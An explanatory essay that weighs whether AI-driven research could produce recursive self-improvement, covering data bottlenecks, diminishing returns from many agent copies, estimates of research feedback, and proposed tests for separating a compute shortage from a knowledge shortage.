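Language models learned most of what they know from human-written text. Chan and colleagues report that from 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Training models on their own checked attempts avoids this limit in mathematics and programming, and partly in AI research, where an agent can often test whether a change helps.

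In a disagreement reported in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects that automated researchers will soon find ways for AI to learn from much less data. We know this is possible because people do it. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed vastly more experience. If AI learned as efficiently as people, it could pick up most new fields from simulations and a few real examples.

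Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that some of the data do not exist yet, because much of what experts know is unrecorded and some questions depend on studies that nobody has done. He thinks that even if every employee of a chip factory wore a camera and explained what they were doing, collecting enough recordings would take months, and the first attempt to learn from them would probably fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says he is already short of experts to design them.

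A theory of cognition would help with Davidson's problem, since it might explain how people learn so much from so little. It would help much less with Reed's, because an AI can't work out from a theory of learning which step in a factory tends to go wrong. The effect on recursive self-improvement depends largely on how much of this knowledge AI research itself requires. An AI may be able to improve the training of language models without knowing how to run a chip factory, but if it then needs more chips, it will depend on people who do.

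### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are improving themselves but does not expect a fast takeoff. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he says that for recursive self-improvement, models must be able to keep improving themselves, each improvement must lead to a bigger one, and the process must not lose efficiency as it continues. He thinks friction will break these conditions, making progress closer to linear than exponential.

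Agents do best when they have a single number to improve, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, but building a leading model means improving many things at once without making others worse. Lambert thinks that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can quickly collect all the low-hanging fruit, but after that, more robots of the same height are of little use.

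Another source of diminishing returns is that many copies of a model tend to have the same ideas. Suppose there are 100 equally obvious ideas and each agent proposes one at random. A hundred agents will propose about 63 different ideas and a thousand will propose nearly all 100, so ten times as many agents produce only about 58% more ideas. A researcher who supervises the agents also runs out of time. Lambert thinks that a person can get a lot out of three or four agents, that some can manage 30 or 40, and that few could think of 300 tasks a day.

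These frictions are real, but they do not show that progress must slow down. Suppose each round of research would return 1.5 times what went into it without friction. If friction took away a fifth of that, the return would be 1.2, and progress would still speed up. If it took away two fifths, the return would be 0.9, and progress would slow down. Lambert gives good reasons to expect losses but does not estimate their size. His point about supervision would also be weaker if AI systems learned to choose and assign tasks themselves, which he expects to be difficult because top researchers rely on intuition.

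### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the returns by asking whether AI progress would speed up by itself if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. In recent years, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. For progress to sustain itself, tripling efficiency would have to triple research effort again without new researchers or chips.

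This can be checked with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining when those 7 points triple research effort, which requires each point to add roughly 15%.

The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive by the spring of 2026. If AI made no difference in early 2025, their productivity rose by 9% per point. They would have had to become more than nine times as productive to reach the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is too high. They conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining itself yet, but that the gain per point seems to be rising.

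The result is sensitive to figures that nobody knows well. The cited estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. If the true figure is 10 and effort still triples each year, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. If the figure is 2.5, the threshold rises to 18%. In a note for METR, two of the researchers who made the calculation call it "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

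Other estimates are also close to the threshold. Chan and colleagues use the ratio of λ to β, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate once AI does all the research, and cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI. If the ratio stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. These figures come from a period when people did the research and compute was growing, so they may not apply to AIs working with a fixed number of chips.

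Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that in such models, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. It seems unlikely that any number of first-year students could do the work of the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore requires AI to become able to do more kinds of research task (capability) and to do more work with the same chips (efficiency).

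Automating more research tasks and making AI more efficient cannot substitute for each other. If AI could do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold at the value of σ that Tadepalli uses (0.61), because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do every task but did not become more efficient, a fixed number of chips would have to cover all of them, and the AI workforce would not grow.

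Each requirement has its own return, which must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide ranges that include values below 1 for both. His model produced an explosion in 49% of runs across different plausible values. Efficiency was usually weaker, and uncertainty about how fast it is improving affected the result more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

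The model leaves out compute for training and experiments, so the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The capability estimate may also be too high. It is based on how quickly AI has become able to complete longer tasks in METR's tests of well-defined software and research problems. If the next improvements require a new understanding of cognition, those tests do not include the work of finding it. In Tadepalli's model, a missing theory would appear as tasks that only people can do, or that neither people nor AI can do.

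### Telling a shortage of knowledge from a shortage of compute

From outside, a company that lacks ideas looks much like one that lacks chips. In both, plenty of AI researchers are at work and progress is slow. The two cases differ in what happens when one input changes:

| Change | If compute is short | If knowledge is short |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the compute, same researchers | Nearly twice as many successful experiments | More experiments, but few more successes |
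| A good idea from outside, same compute | It joins a queue of other good ideas | Results improve quickly |
| More AI researchers, same compute | They wait for chips | They propose more of the same ideas |

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but AI agents could replace the human teams. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They also want companies to publish how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. If a company spends its money well, the share that goes to each input indicates how much that input contributes. However, spending data can't reveal a shortage of something nobody can buy, such as a theory of cognition.

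A few small studies already resemble these tests. In the Tsinghua experiments, an agent did better, with no extra time or hardware, once someone named a better strategy. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied left much of their budget unspent, and faster chips did not improve the papers in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*. At that scale, the agents seem to have lacked judgement. Evidence from inside the largest companies points to a different limit. Anthropic's employees say they have far more ideas than they can pursue, which suggests a shortage of compute or of time to check results, unless most of the ideas are bad.

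Researchers and AI systems could test that last possibility by writing down, before each large training run, which changes they expect to help and by how much, then comparing those predictions with the results. If the predictions are usually right and the list of good ideas keeps growing, more chips should speed up progress. If changes that looked good in small experiments often fail in large ones, more chips would help mainly by allowing more trial and error, and finding out why the small experiments were misleading would help more.
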